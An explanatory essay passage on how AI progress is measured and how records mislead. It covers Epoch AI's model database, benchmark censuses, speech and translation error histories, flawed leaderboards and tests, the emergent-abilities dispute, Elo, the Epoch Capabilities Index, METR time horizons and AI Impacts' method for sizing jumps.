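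Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, lists models instead of benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires that a model learned from data, which rules out a conventional chess program however strong it is, and that somebody actually trained it. Epoch marks a listed model as notable if it meets any one of several conditions, such as more than a million monthly users, a high training cost, many citations, or the best result on a recognised benchmark.

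Most of these conditions favour models whose success is already known. Another condition is historical significance, which can include influence on later AI. This is reasonable for a database of important models, but it makes selection depend on hindsight. An early neural network can qualify because neural networks later prevailed, while an equally promising model from an approach that failed cannot qualify in this way. The citation threshold has also changed. The documentation requires over 5,000 citations, but the Epoch AI page that presents the database still says 1,000.

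In June 2026 Epoch's database had 3,545 models, with 215 from before 2010 and 3,306 from 2010 or later, which leaves 24 unaccounted for. The fifteenfold difference can't measure growth in the field, because Epoch searches for new models every week but took the early ones mainly from textbooks and reviews. Haigh found neural networks missing from major textbooks of the 1970s and 1980s, so relying on textbooks is a serious weakness in the coverage of early work.

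Epoch does record inputs, and it is unusually open about its uncertainty. It expects its "confident" estimates of training computation to be within a factor of 3 of the truth, "likely" ones within 10 and "speculative" ones within 30. If one model's speculative estimate is ten times another's, the model with the lower estimate could still have used more computation.

### Two attempts at a census

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) used Papers with Code, which has since closed, to study computer vision and language processing as a whole. It found 3,765 benchmarks covering 947 tasks. Only 1,935 of the benchmarks (51 percent) had results from three or more dates. For the rest, nobody can tell a steady trend from a jump, because a straight line fits any two points.

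The researchers then used a program to group the frontier series by the shape of their curves. They included only series with at least five record results spread over at least a year. This left 1,079 series from 654 benchmarks, some of which have more than one scoring rule.

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
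| Little change, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

The counts sum correctly, but they cover only about one benchmark in six. Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on benchmarks is unpredictable and prone to sudden bursts. Their table of curve shapes supports a milder claim, since continuous growth is the largest group and bursts the smallest. The program also had to put every curve into one of three groups, so some of the 460 labeled continuous may be only roughly so.

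Missing data probably exaggerates the bursts. To check how complete Papers with Code was, the researchers picked 20 datasets at random and found 7,595 papers that had introduced or cited them. They read 365 of the citing papers and counted 14 with record results, which implies about 291 in the whole group (14/365 × 7,595). Papers with Code had 95, about a third of that estimate.

That estimate rests on only 14 papers, so its ordinary margin of error runs from about a fifth to a little over half. It is also unclear whether the 14 include records that Papers with Code already had. If the site was missing all 14, the total would be 291 + 95 = 386 and the coverage only a quarter.

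Suppose the best score on a test rises by two points a year: 50, 52, 54, 56, 58, 60. If a collection has only the first, second and last results, its best recorded score stays at 52 for four years and then jumps to 60. Missing results can therefore make steady growth look like little change followed by a burst, so a compiler who finds a burst should search for more papers from the quiet years before it. A real jump disappears from the record only if the result that made it is missing or has the wrong date.

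Ott and colleagues also drew maps of progress across tasks, on which they measured each new record by its share of a benchmark's total gain:

rᵢ = (Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁) / (M − A)

Here Rᵢ is the new record, Rᵢ₋₁ the previous one, A the first result and M the best so far. If the records run 60, 62, 70, the last step counts as 8/10, or 80 percent, of all progress. If someone later scores 90, the same step falls to 8/30, or 27 percent. The measure helps show when most of the gains on a benchmark came, but recent steps will look large on any benchmark where scores can still rise a lot.

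On these maps, large gains in language processing cluster slightly around 2018 and 2019, while those in computer vision show no such simple pattern. The data go back only to 2008, so the census doesn't cover the first years of the century.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) covers algorithms, which are step-by-step methods for solving problems such as sorting a list, going back to the 1940s. It responds to a 2010 report by the American president's science advisers, which claimed that better algorithms had contributed far more than faster processors in many areas. The report's evidence was a single example from linear programming, a way of finding the best plan within fixed limits, such as a factory's production plan.

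To avoid choosing problems by their success, Sherry and Thompson drew them from 57 textbooks, one for each of eleven branches of computing in each decade since the 1960s, where one existed. They included every problem that a textbook treated as important and at least one research paper had addressed. This gave them 113 families of algorithms, each containing the different methods for one problem. The families contained 276 initial algorithms and improvements in total, an average of (276 − 113)/113 = 1.44 improvements per family.

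About half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved enough to make previously hopeless calculations practical. For problems with a million pieces of data, the median family improved by 15 percent a year, and 30 percent of families improved faster than computer hardware. The science advisers' example was therefore real but not typical.

A flat line can mean that the work is finished. *Algorithm Improvement*, a later keynote talk, estimates that nearly two-thirds of the problems already have algorithms as fast as theory allows, at least for very large inputs. Those lines can't rise any further, so a record shouldn't label them "stalled."

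Yearly averages can also hide jumps. One of the 113 problems is to find the stretch of a list of numbers with the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, needed about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982 another needed only about n, a trillionfold improvement for a list of a million numbers. Nobody has improved on it since. Averaged over the 42 years from 1977 to 2019, the gain is 93 percent a year, which looks like rapid, steady progress. Sherry and Thompson point out that algorithms generally improve in large, rare steps, whereas hardware has improved smoothly.

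Their census has little direct bearing on modern AI because it includes only exact methods with guaranteed answers, which rules out speech recognition, translation and nearly everything else neural networks do. Textbook authors may also favour problems with a good story of improvement, in which case even "about half" understates how many problems never improved.

### Speech and translation since 2000

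Popular histories contain few results from 2000 to 2011. Researchers in speech recognition and machine translation measured their systems throughout those years, though they often changed the test.

Switchboard is a collection of recorded telephone conversations between strangers. The usual score on it is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The table lists scores on one set of Switchboard recordings, which the American standards institute NIST used in its 2000 evaluation.

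| Year | Word error rate | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 19.3% | Cambridge University |
| 2011 | 16.1% | Microsoft |
| 2014 | 10.4% | IBM |
| 2015 | 8.0% | IBM |
| 2016 | 5.9% | Microsoft |
| 2017 | 5.1% | Microsoft |
| 2021 | 4.3% | IBM |

Errors fell by about a sixth in the first eleven years, by two-thirds in the next six, and by another sixth in the four after that. Progress in the first period was probably greater than the table shows. IBM reported an error rate of 15.2 percent in an official evaluation in 2004, but the evaluation used different recordings, so the result can't go in the same series. The government programme behind those evaluations ended soon afterwards, and researchers then had less reason to report results on telephone speech.

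In 2011, Frank Seide, Gang Li and Dong Yu of Microsoft used a neural network to cut the error rate in speech recognition to 16.1 percent, about a third lower than the 23.6 percent of a conventional system trained on the same 309 hours of speech. The result has a reputation as the moment when neural networks transformed the field. A conventional system trained on about 2,000 hours came close, with an error rate of 17.1 percent, and IBM researchers later got about 14.5 percent from one that adapted to each speaker.

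The neural network was much better than comparable systems but did not clearly set a record. Even if 14.5 percent is the right starting error rate for the neural period, the rate had fallen by only a quarter since 2000, and it then fell by about 65 percent by 2017. Switchboard is therefore good evidence that progress sped up in the 2010s, but weak evidence of a jump in 2011.

The date when machines matched people on this test is also uncertain. Microsoft announced in October 2016 that its system had matched professional transcribers, who got 5.9 percent of the words wrong. A few months later, other transcribers working for IBM checked their work more carefully and got 5.1 percent wrong, a rate Microsoft's system matched in August 2017. In 2021 Zoltán Tüske, George Saon and Brian Kingsbury of IBM described their own result as practically reaching the limit of the benchmark, which has since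 lost most of its value for comparing systems.

For translation, the commonest automatic score since 2002 has been BLEU, which compares a program's output with human translations:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

The four values of p are the shares of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences that also occur in the human versions. B is a penalty for translations that are too short. Shares of 0.60, 0.40, 0.25 and 0.16 without a penalty give a BLEU score of 0.31, which researchers usually write as 31. Eckersley and Nasser used BLEU but cautioned that only human readers can really judge a translation.

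The scores from the 2000s don't form a single frontier series. In NIST's 2005 evaluation, Google's Arabic-to-English system had the best score, about 51. In 2006 the best score in the main contest was about 43. NIST had added posts from internet newsgroups and transcripts of broadcasts to the news articles in the test, so joining the two years' scores would show a decline in translation quality that didn't happen.

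Experiments on a fixed test are more informative. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google reported that each doubling of the English text their system learned from added roughly half a BLEU point, though the gain was smaller for the very largest collections. Someone who knew how fast Google was collecting text could have predicted much of this steady progress.

The next decade has better records. Rico Sennrich, then at the University of Edinburgh, compared English-to-German systems from successive years on the same news articles from 2013. Conventional systems based on matching phrases barely improved, from 20.3 in 2013 to 21.5 in 2016. A neural system from the University of Montreal scored 18.9 in 2015, and Edinburgh's neural system scored 24.7 in 2016.

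The neural systems improved by 5.8 points in a year. The frontier rose by 2.7 points, because by 2015 another conventional system, which used grammar, had reached 22.0. The frontier's gain was still more than double the previous year's. A frontier series leaves out the neural systems' rapid improvement while they were behind.

On a similar test from 2014, the best English-to-German score rose from 20.7 that year to 28.4 in 2017, with Google's Transformer, the neural-network design that most language models now use. In 2018 Sergey Edunov and colleagues at Facebook and Google reached 35.0, or 33.8 under a stricter way of calculating BLEU. Much of the gain over 2017 came from extra training examples, which they generated from 226 million German sentences.

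After that the record hardly moved, and researchers gradually abandoned it. Two good translations can use quite different words, so BLEU becomes less useful as systems improve. The main annual translation contest has long relied on human judges for its final rankings. In 2024 a general-purpose language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was among the winners in most language pairs. The BLEU series therefore goes flat at the end because researchers moved to other measures, and this is not evidence that translation stopped improving.

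### How single entries mislead

A complete list of published results can still mislead, because some of the results come from flawed experiments. In metric learning, a program learns to judge how similar two images are, and published results suggested large gains over more than a decade. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020), Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim retrained old and new methods with the same neural network and the same amount of tuning, and most of the difference disappeared. Some researchers had given their new methods better networks than the older methods had, or had tuned their methods on the test data.

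Maurizio Ferrari Dacrema, Paolo Cremonesi and Dietmar Jannach found much the same with programs that recommend films or products. For *Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (2019), they tried to reproduce 18 neural methods from leading conferences and succeeded with only seven. Simple, well-tuned methods often beat six of those seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear one.

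In information retrieval, the study of search engines, Wei Yang and colleagues collected results on a standard set of news articles for a 2019 paper on what they called the "neural hype". They found no upward trend, and the best result was about ten years old. Researchers had kept reporting improvements because they compared their new methods with weak ones. If five papers each report a 10 percent gain over the same old method, someone compiling a record could carelessly multiply them into a 61 percent gain (1.1⁵ = 1.61) when the best result has improved by only 10 percent.

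But that stall didn't last. Jimmy Lin, a prominent sceptic who co-wrote the paper, published a recantation later in 2019, after systems built on the language model BERT had made real gains on the same articles. The record should include both findings, because a compiler who stopped at the first would have missed the start of an advance.

Retesting can't help when developers never publish their failures. On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the votes give each model a rating similar to Elo. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that some companies could test many versions privately and publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed how much this had helped these companies.

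Suppose 27 versions are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will on average be about 20 points above the true value. In practice the versions differ, so choosing the highest-rated one also selects for real quality. Meta's case involved more than luck, because the version of Llama 4 it advertised, which ranked second, was an experimental one tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public ranked about 32nd.

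The tests can be faulty too. SWE-bench measures how well models fix real software bugs, using a program to check each repair. In 2024 OpenAI paid experienced programmers to review the problems and kept 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it audited 138 of those, which models often failed, and found that at least 59.4 percent had tests that could reject a correct repair. That is about 82 problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. If those tests rejected every correct repair, a system that fixed every bug correctly would score no more than about 84 percent, and someone compiling a record of progress might mistake that ceiling for a slowdown. The audit also found that some of the problems were in leading models' training data, which raises scores.

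In June 2026, Epoch AI updated FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems, to address errors in 42 percent of them. The hardest level went from 50 problems to 43. If a model had solved 20 of the original 50 and none of the seven that were dropped, its score would rise from 40 to 47 percent without any change in the model. The old and new scores therefore belong in separate series, and the best way to link them is to run the same older models on both versions.

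## Choosing a scale that does not create or hide jumps

Even a complete and accurate record can show a jump that comes only from the scoring rule. Suppose a task takes ten steps, and a system passes only if it gets all ten right. If the steps succeed or fail independently, a system that gets each one right with probability p passes with probability p¹⁰. Suppose also that accuracy on single steps rises by ten percentage points a year, except in the last year, when it rises by eight.

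| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps right | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| Whole tasks passed | 0.1% | 0.6% | 3% | 11% | 35% | 82% |

Single-step accuracy climbs steadily, but the pass rate appears to stall for three years and then jump. A straight line fitted to the pass rates from years 1 to 4 would have given a forecast of about 16 percent for year 6. If the test had only 50 tasks, the system would pass an average of 0.05 of them in year 1 and 0.3 in year 2, so its published score would most likely be zero in both years.

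The same rule can hide a jump. If single-step accuracy suddenly rose from 50 to 70 percent, the pass rate would rise only from 0.1 to 3 percent, and few people would notice.

### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, and it couldn't have been predicted by extending the smaller models' results. The paper lists dozens of examples. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models with fewer than 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) scored close to zero, while those with 13 billion or more did far better. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² arithmetic operations or fewer did no better than guessing, while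 models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did much better.

A flat line had already misled people. GPT-3 failed Word in Context, a test of word meanings, at every size, so its developers suspected that its design was the problem and suggested building a different kind of model. Google's PaLM had the same design but used about eight times as much computation, and it scored well above chance.

Wei and colleagues saw that scoring could partly explain sudden gains. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 language benchmarks, small models were already giving the right answers more probability while their scores stayed near chance. But they thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, because sudden gains also appeared on classification tasks, which have no chain of steps to get right.

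Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of metric could explain nearly all the sudden jumps in ability seen as models grow. They assumed that a model's chance p of producing the right next token (a word or piece of a word) rises smoothly with its size. The chance that an answer L tokens long is entirely right is then about p^L, while the average number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95 raises the exact-match score from 8 to 33 to 77 percent, while the average number of wrong tokens falls from 2 to 1 to 0.25.

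They tried this on four GPT-3 models with between 350 million and 175 billion parameters, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. With exact-match scoring, accuracy on longer answers jumped as the models got larger. The jump disappeared when they scored the same outputs by the number of token corrections needed. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match.

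Schaeffer and colleagues counted which metrics produced the claimed cases of emergence in BIG-Bench. More than 92 percent came from two metrics, exact match and whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability. Choosing an option takes only one step, but that metric can also create a jump, since with two options, a shift from 49 to 51 percent in the correct option's probability turns a wrong answer into a right one. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately created "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks, for example by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a set correctly.

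They also suspected that some of the jumps were due to chance. BIG-Bench had at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about ten families of models, so some combinations were bound to look sudden. (Those figures multiply to 88,000 combinations, although the paper puts the total at around a million.) They claimed that the published examples of emergent abilities were probably artefacts, but not that language models can't have such abilities.

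### Which objections stand

Wei, in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, replied that exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 is closer than −2.591, but partial credit for it is little evidence of whether the model can add. Wei is right about usefulness, since a company deciding whether to let a program do its accounts needs the pass rate. But the single-step rate is more relevant to whether this year's models could have been predicted from last year's.

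Wei's other objection is that a smooth measure gives warning only if somebody can use it to predict the pass rate, and he had seen no substantial evidence that anyone could. Schaeffer later helped explain why this is hard in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), which studied five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For about 90 percent of the questions in one science set, the correlation between the models' training computation and their log probability for the right answer was above 0.75. When the researchers counted only the right answer's share of the probability given to the listed options, the correlation was that high for only about 40 percent of the questions. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

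A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options as well as the right one. A small model might give the right option a probability of 3 percent and the most likely wrong one 2 percent, and so get the question right. A larger model might give them 6 and 8 percent and get it wrong, even though it gives the right option twice the probability the small model did. So anyone forecasting the score also has to forecast how the probabilities of the wrong options will change.

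Some thresholds also remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch and compared their scores with their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. On MMLU, where guessing among the four options would score 25 percent, the models stayed near that level until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The threshold was almost the same for a Chinese exam collection and two sets of mathematics problems.

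On the two exam collections, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis using the probability of the right answer and the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in a model's probabilities. The threshold remained under both of these continuous measures. Performance improved gradually once the loss fell below it, so the threshold marks a change in the rate of improvement rather than a jump.

*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical counterexample, an artificial retrieval task that a Transformer can't solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers. Changing the metric would not enable a model with too few layers to solve it. This proves that real thresholds can exist, though not that the famous examples were among them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a survey of deep-learning theory, argues that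 metrics or mixtures of different tasks partly explain many of the reported jumps, and that some of the others are real.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, discusses whether an ability should still count as emergent if a finer metric shows it growing smoothly. For a history of progress, it matters more that this dispute is about model size rather than dates. PaLM came in versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, so an ability that grows gradually between 62 and 540 billion would look like a sudden jump. Whether it also looks like a jump over time depends on whether anyone released a model of intermediate size in the meantime.

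### "Human level" as a pass mark

Human level is also a pass mark, and its height depends on which humans took the test. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image classification* (2020) estimates how long programs took to go from beginner to expert level at labelling photographs. The test allows five guesses per photograph, and only one has to be correct. The beginners were five volunteers with no time limit, who got 74 to 89 percent right, with a median of 81. The expert was the better of two people who had learned many of the categories, and got 94.9 percent right.

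By these standards, the neural network AlexNet passed the beginners in 2012, getting 15.3 percent of the pictures wrong, and another network passed the expert in 2015, getting 4.5 percent wrong, so the crossing from beginner to expert took three years. If AI Impacts had used the best of its volunteers as the beginner standard, who got 11 percent wrong, AlexNet would not have met it and the crossing would have taken less time. The 2015 date is also uncertain because the expert labelled only 1,500 pictures. The usual margin of error on the expert's 5.1 percent is about 1.1 points either way, and the 2015 network's 4.5 percent falls within that margin.

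In Go, the same crossing took between 30 and 49 years. The first Go program dates from 1968, and Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, puts programs above human beginners by 1987 at the latest. The paper dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. The early figures are informed guesses, because programs rarely played in tournaments and so had no ratings.

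The time a program takes to cross the range of human skill depends on the width of that range as much as on the program, so the faster crossing in image recognition does not mean that progress there was ten times as fast. Go professionals train from childhood, so the range from beginner to champion is very wide. The range for labelling photographs is narrower, because hardly anyone does it competitively and the experts had practised on only a few hundred. A program that gains 50 Elo points a year needs 40 years to cross a human range of 2,000 points, but three years to cross one of 150.

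### Error rates and their logarithms

An error rate can be measured without comparing the system to humans. In the comments on *Singularity Skepticism 3*, a blog post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, the computer scientist Ed Felten calls it a clear natural measure for image recognition. But a drop of one percentage point can be a small or a large improvement, depending on the starting rate. Raising accuracy from 80 to 90 percent gains ten times as many points as raising it from 98 to 99 percent, yet both halve the number of errors.

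On a graph of the logarithm of the error rate, every halving of the error rate is the same size, so a system that halves its errors every two years produces a straight line. On a graph of plain accuracy, the same system would appear to slow down as it approached 100 percent.

Faulty questions distort the logarithmic scale most when errors are rare. Suppose a system's true error rate falls from 8 to 4 to 2 to 1 percent, but the answer key rejects 1 percent of correct answers. The measured rates are about 8.9, 5.0, 3.0 and 2.0 percent. These are successive drops of 44, 40 and 33 percent, so steady halving looks like a slowdown. The scale stops being useful for measuring progress when most of the measured errors are mistakes in the key.

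Small tests also make error rates near zero unreliable. A system that gets 1 percent of 500 questions wrong makes five mistakes, and a little luck could make it three or eight. On a logarithmic graph, the gap between three and eight mistakes is larger than a halving of the error rate.

### Elo

A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent can expect to score about 64 percent of the available game points, at any level of play. Chess programs had gained about 50 Elo points a year when Princeton CITP discussed them in 2018, and the graph of their ratings was close to a straight line.

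But the same results can produce an exponential curve. If someone replaces each rating R with 10^(R/400), the new ratings predict the same results, using the ratio between two players' ratings instead of the difference. A program that gains 50 points a year on the ordinary scale then doubles its new rating every 2.4 years. Princeton CITP prefers the ordinary scale, partly because the American chess federation divided human players into classes 200 points wide well before anyone was arguing about AI. That convention is reasonable, but game results can't establish which scale is right.

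Elo gaps depend on luck as well as skill. Lewis points out in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* that the stronger side wins more reliably in tennis than in football, so a similar difference in skill can produce a larger rating gap in tennis. Elo points from different games are therefore not interchangeable.

Elo has no fixed maximum, but perfect play can limit how high ratings go in a particular game. Suppose a program plays the wrong move 1 percent of the time and makes 50 moves a game. It errs about once every two games, so it should draw at least roughly half its games against a perfect player and score at least 25 percent. Its rating would then be within about 200 points of the perfect player's. Princeton CITP cited an estimate of about 3600 for perfect play, when the best programs were at roughly 3400 to 3500. Top programs now draw so often from the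 normal starting position that tournaments begin their games from lopsided ones. Ratings from those games partly measure skill at positions that the programs would never have reached by themselves.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score based on many benchmarks, which play much the same part as opponents in a chess tournament. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the formula behind it:

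score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues could not observe any of the three directly, so they estimated them together by finding the values that brought the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover less than a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

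They set the zero and the unit by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense language test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The table shows the scores the formula predicts from their capability estimates for four models, on WinoGrande and on an invented harder test with a difficulty of 2.5 and a slope of 4.

| Model | Capability | WinoGrande | Invented harder test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 83% | 3% |
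| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 | 86% | 6% |
| o1-mini-high | 2.16 | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-5-high | 2.65 | 93% | 65% |

The same models seem to improve slowly on one test and suddenly on the other. If the formula is right, combining the scores from both tests recovers the models' underlying improvement.

One unit of capability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7 on WinoGrande and by about 55 on the harder test. The published index uses a different scale, which puts GPT-5 at 150. That number is as arbitrary as the average of 100 on an IQ test, so a model at 150 isn't 50 percent more capable than one at 100.

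The mix of benchmarks can distort the scale. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves doubles its weight, and adding coding tests favours models that are good at coding. A single number also can't show that a model is strong in one area and weak in another. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test that required them to interpret images.

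The index is least reliable at the top of its scale. The newest benchmarks are so hard that most models score close to zero, which shows only that the difficulty is far above the models' ability. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for these benchmarks are probably too high. The index also needs a constant supply of new tests because models eventually score near the maximum on older ones.

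### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures capability by the length of task a model can complete. It estimates how long each task takes skilled people, mostly by timing them, and has the model attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve for the chance of success, which Lewis gives in a form equivalent to

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^α)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, α determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the model's chance of success is 50 percent. With a horizon of one hour and α = 1, the model completes 80 percent of 15-minute tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. Its horizon at 80 percent reliability is therefore 15 minutes.

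Researchers usually plot the horizon on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling of task length covers the same distance. Lewis calculates that a model's horizon doubles with about every extra 6 percent of METR's tasks it completes. So a straight line on the usual graph means that the number of tasks completed rises at a roughly constant rate.

The human times depend on who did the tasks. On tasks taken from METR's own code, METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as its hired testers. If everyone timed were equally slow, all the horizons would be too long by the same factor and the doubling time wouldn't change. But if the people who did the long tasks were slower or faster, relative to experts, than those who did the short ones, the estimated doubling time would be wrong.

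Because of the mix of tasks, a model's time horizon can fall when it passes more of them. Lewis describes editing the results for Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, so that it passes all the short tasks it had failed. Its time horizon falls by about a quarter, because the extra successes make the fitted curve steeper and it drops below 50 percent at a shorter task length.

The measure becomes unreliable when a model can do most of the longest tasks. Suppose the longest tasks in a collection take eight hours and a model completes 75 percent of them. Its horizon would be 24 hours with α = 1 but about 14 with α = 2, and the collection has no tasks longer than eight hours to test which is right. METR calls its readings above 16 hours unreliable.

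### Does capability have a natural scale?

Lewis argues that no graph of AI capability has a vertical axis on which equal distances mean equal improvements. A runner who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is about half as fast as a professional. But someone who scores six out of ten on a maths test isn't 50 percent better at maths than someone who scores four. The scores are decent evidence that the first person is better, but poor evidence of how much better.

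The two best-known graphs of AI progress have this problem. The ECI rises in a roughly straight line, while the time horizon grows exponentially. Ho and colleagues found that the horizon in minutes is roughly e^(3.69C − 4.58), where C is capability, so each unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40. This makes the time horizon graph look explosive and the ECI graph look steady, although they show nearly the same data on different scales.

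Treating capability as proportional to the time horizon leads to odd conclusions. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 had one of 719, so the 426-minute gain would be a bigger advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. On the logarithmic scale, the step is about 1.3 doublings, which is large but believable. Lewis thinks the logarithmic scale is closer to most people's intuitions, but that doesn't mean capability grows in a straight line.

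A scale can also create an apparent speed-up if the kind of test changes partway along it. METR's shortest tasks are mostly single actions, while many longer ones require a series of actions. As in the ten-step example, a small gain on single actions greatly improves the chance of completing a long series, so steady improvement could appear to speed up as models reach the longer tasks. Lewis also found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones in the ECI's statistics. He suggests that both measures show a speed-up in 2024 partly because people had started giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. He calls this evidence far from conclusive, because the newer tests may really separate models better, and the ECI's formula may correctly account for that.

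The effects of AI can also jump while the graph stays smooth. Lewis believes that programs that write code with little supervision have already transformed software engineering, yet the time horizon stayed on its trend as the models behind that change came out. Those models may have crossed a threshold of usefulness that matters to programmers but doesn't correspond to any special point on METR's scale. For that reason, he considers economic measures such as revenue the least bad summary, although they also reflect prices, fashion and how quickly companies adopt new tools.

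The best reply to Lewis is that people can test a scale by its predictions. He mentions an example himself from chess, where Elo ratings originally assumed a bell curve. This predicted fewer wins by weaker players than actually happened, so chess officials changed the formula. The evidence from AI benchmarks is not yet as clear. A straight line with cut-offs at 0 and 100 percent fits Ho and colleagues' data about as well as the S-shaped curve, though the two imply different distances between models.

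Ho and colleagues tested their scale against METR's results. They used about 60 percent of the models that METR had measured to estimate the relationship between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then predicted the horizons of the rest. The predictions accounted for 85 percent of the variation, compared with 75 percent for scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and a median of 62 percent for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. The combined scale therefore contains information about tasks outside its own benchmarks, which is evidence against it being an arbitrary transformation.

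The test is still limited, because the researchers chose at random which models to predict, which is easier than predicting later ones, and because both measures rely heavily on coding and technical problems. Predicting later models is closer to what a historian of jumps needs. Ho and colleagues tried this by extending the trend in capability from September 2024, just before the first reasoning models, because that was about the worst possible moment to make a forecast. The extended trend was only slightly too low for the following year.

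## Measuring a jump in years of earlier progress

With a record and a scale, a historian can calculate how large a jump was. AI Impacts gives the answer in years, which makes it possible to compare an advance in shipbuilding with one in image recognition. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes a procedure with five steps:

1. Choose a metric and collect its record results, entering the best figure known for certain at each date. An advance that came at some unknown time between 2010 and 2015 goes in at 2015.
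2. Judge the shape of the trend before the new record. The researchers assume a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly follow something else.
3. Work out the trend's average yearly rate from its first and last points.
4. Divide the new gain by that rate.
5. Subtract the years since the previous record.

As a formula:

years ahead = (new record − previous record) / yearly rate − years since the previous record

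Suppose a metric had been rising by two units a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now reaches 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of earlier progress, but only five years have passed, so the new record is 95 years ahead of the trend. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses logarithms. If a quantity had been doubling every four years and then grew eightfold in one year, it doubled three times. That would have taken 12 years at the earlier rate, so the quantity is 11 years ahead.

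AI Impacts counts a result as a jump if it equals at least ten years of progress at the earlier rate, and as a large jump if it equals at least a hundred. Some results pass these thresholds only because the earlier data were sparse or erratic. A researcher therefore looks at each jump and judges, without a formula, whether it departs clearly enough from an established trend to be called robust. AI Impacts found 88 jumps and judged only 20 of them robust.

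The researchers also have to decide when an old trend has ended. They start a new one only after two surprisingly fast results in a row.

### AlexNet

AlexNet, the neural network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, is a popular candidate for a jump in AI. The contest asks programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories after training on about 1.2 million examples. The winners mislabelled 28.2 percent of the photographs in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. AlexNet mislabelled 16.4 percent. (The 15.3 percent that people often quote comes from a version that also trained on photographs from outside the contest.)

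The error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in a year, and AlexNet cut it by another 9.4 the next year. At the earlier pace, that drop would have taken 9.4/2.4 = 3.9 years, so AlexNet was 2.9 years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* rounds this to three years. It also gets four years using the logarithm of the error rate and six using 1 divided by the error rate. AI Impacts considers both of these more plausible as straight-line trends than the raw error rate. All three results are below ten years.

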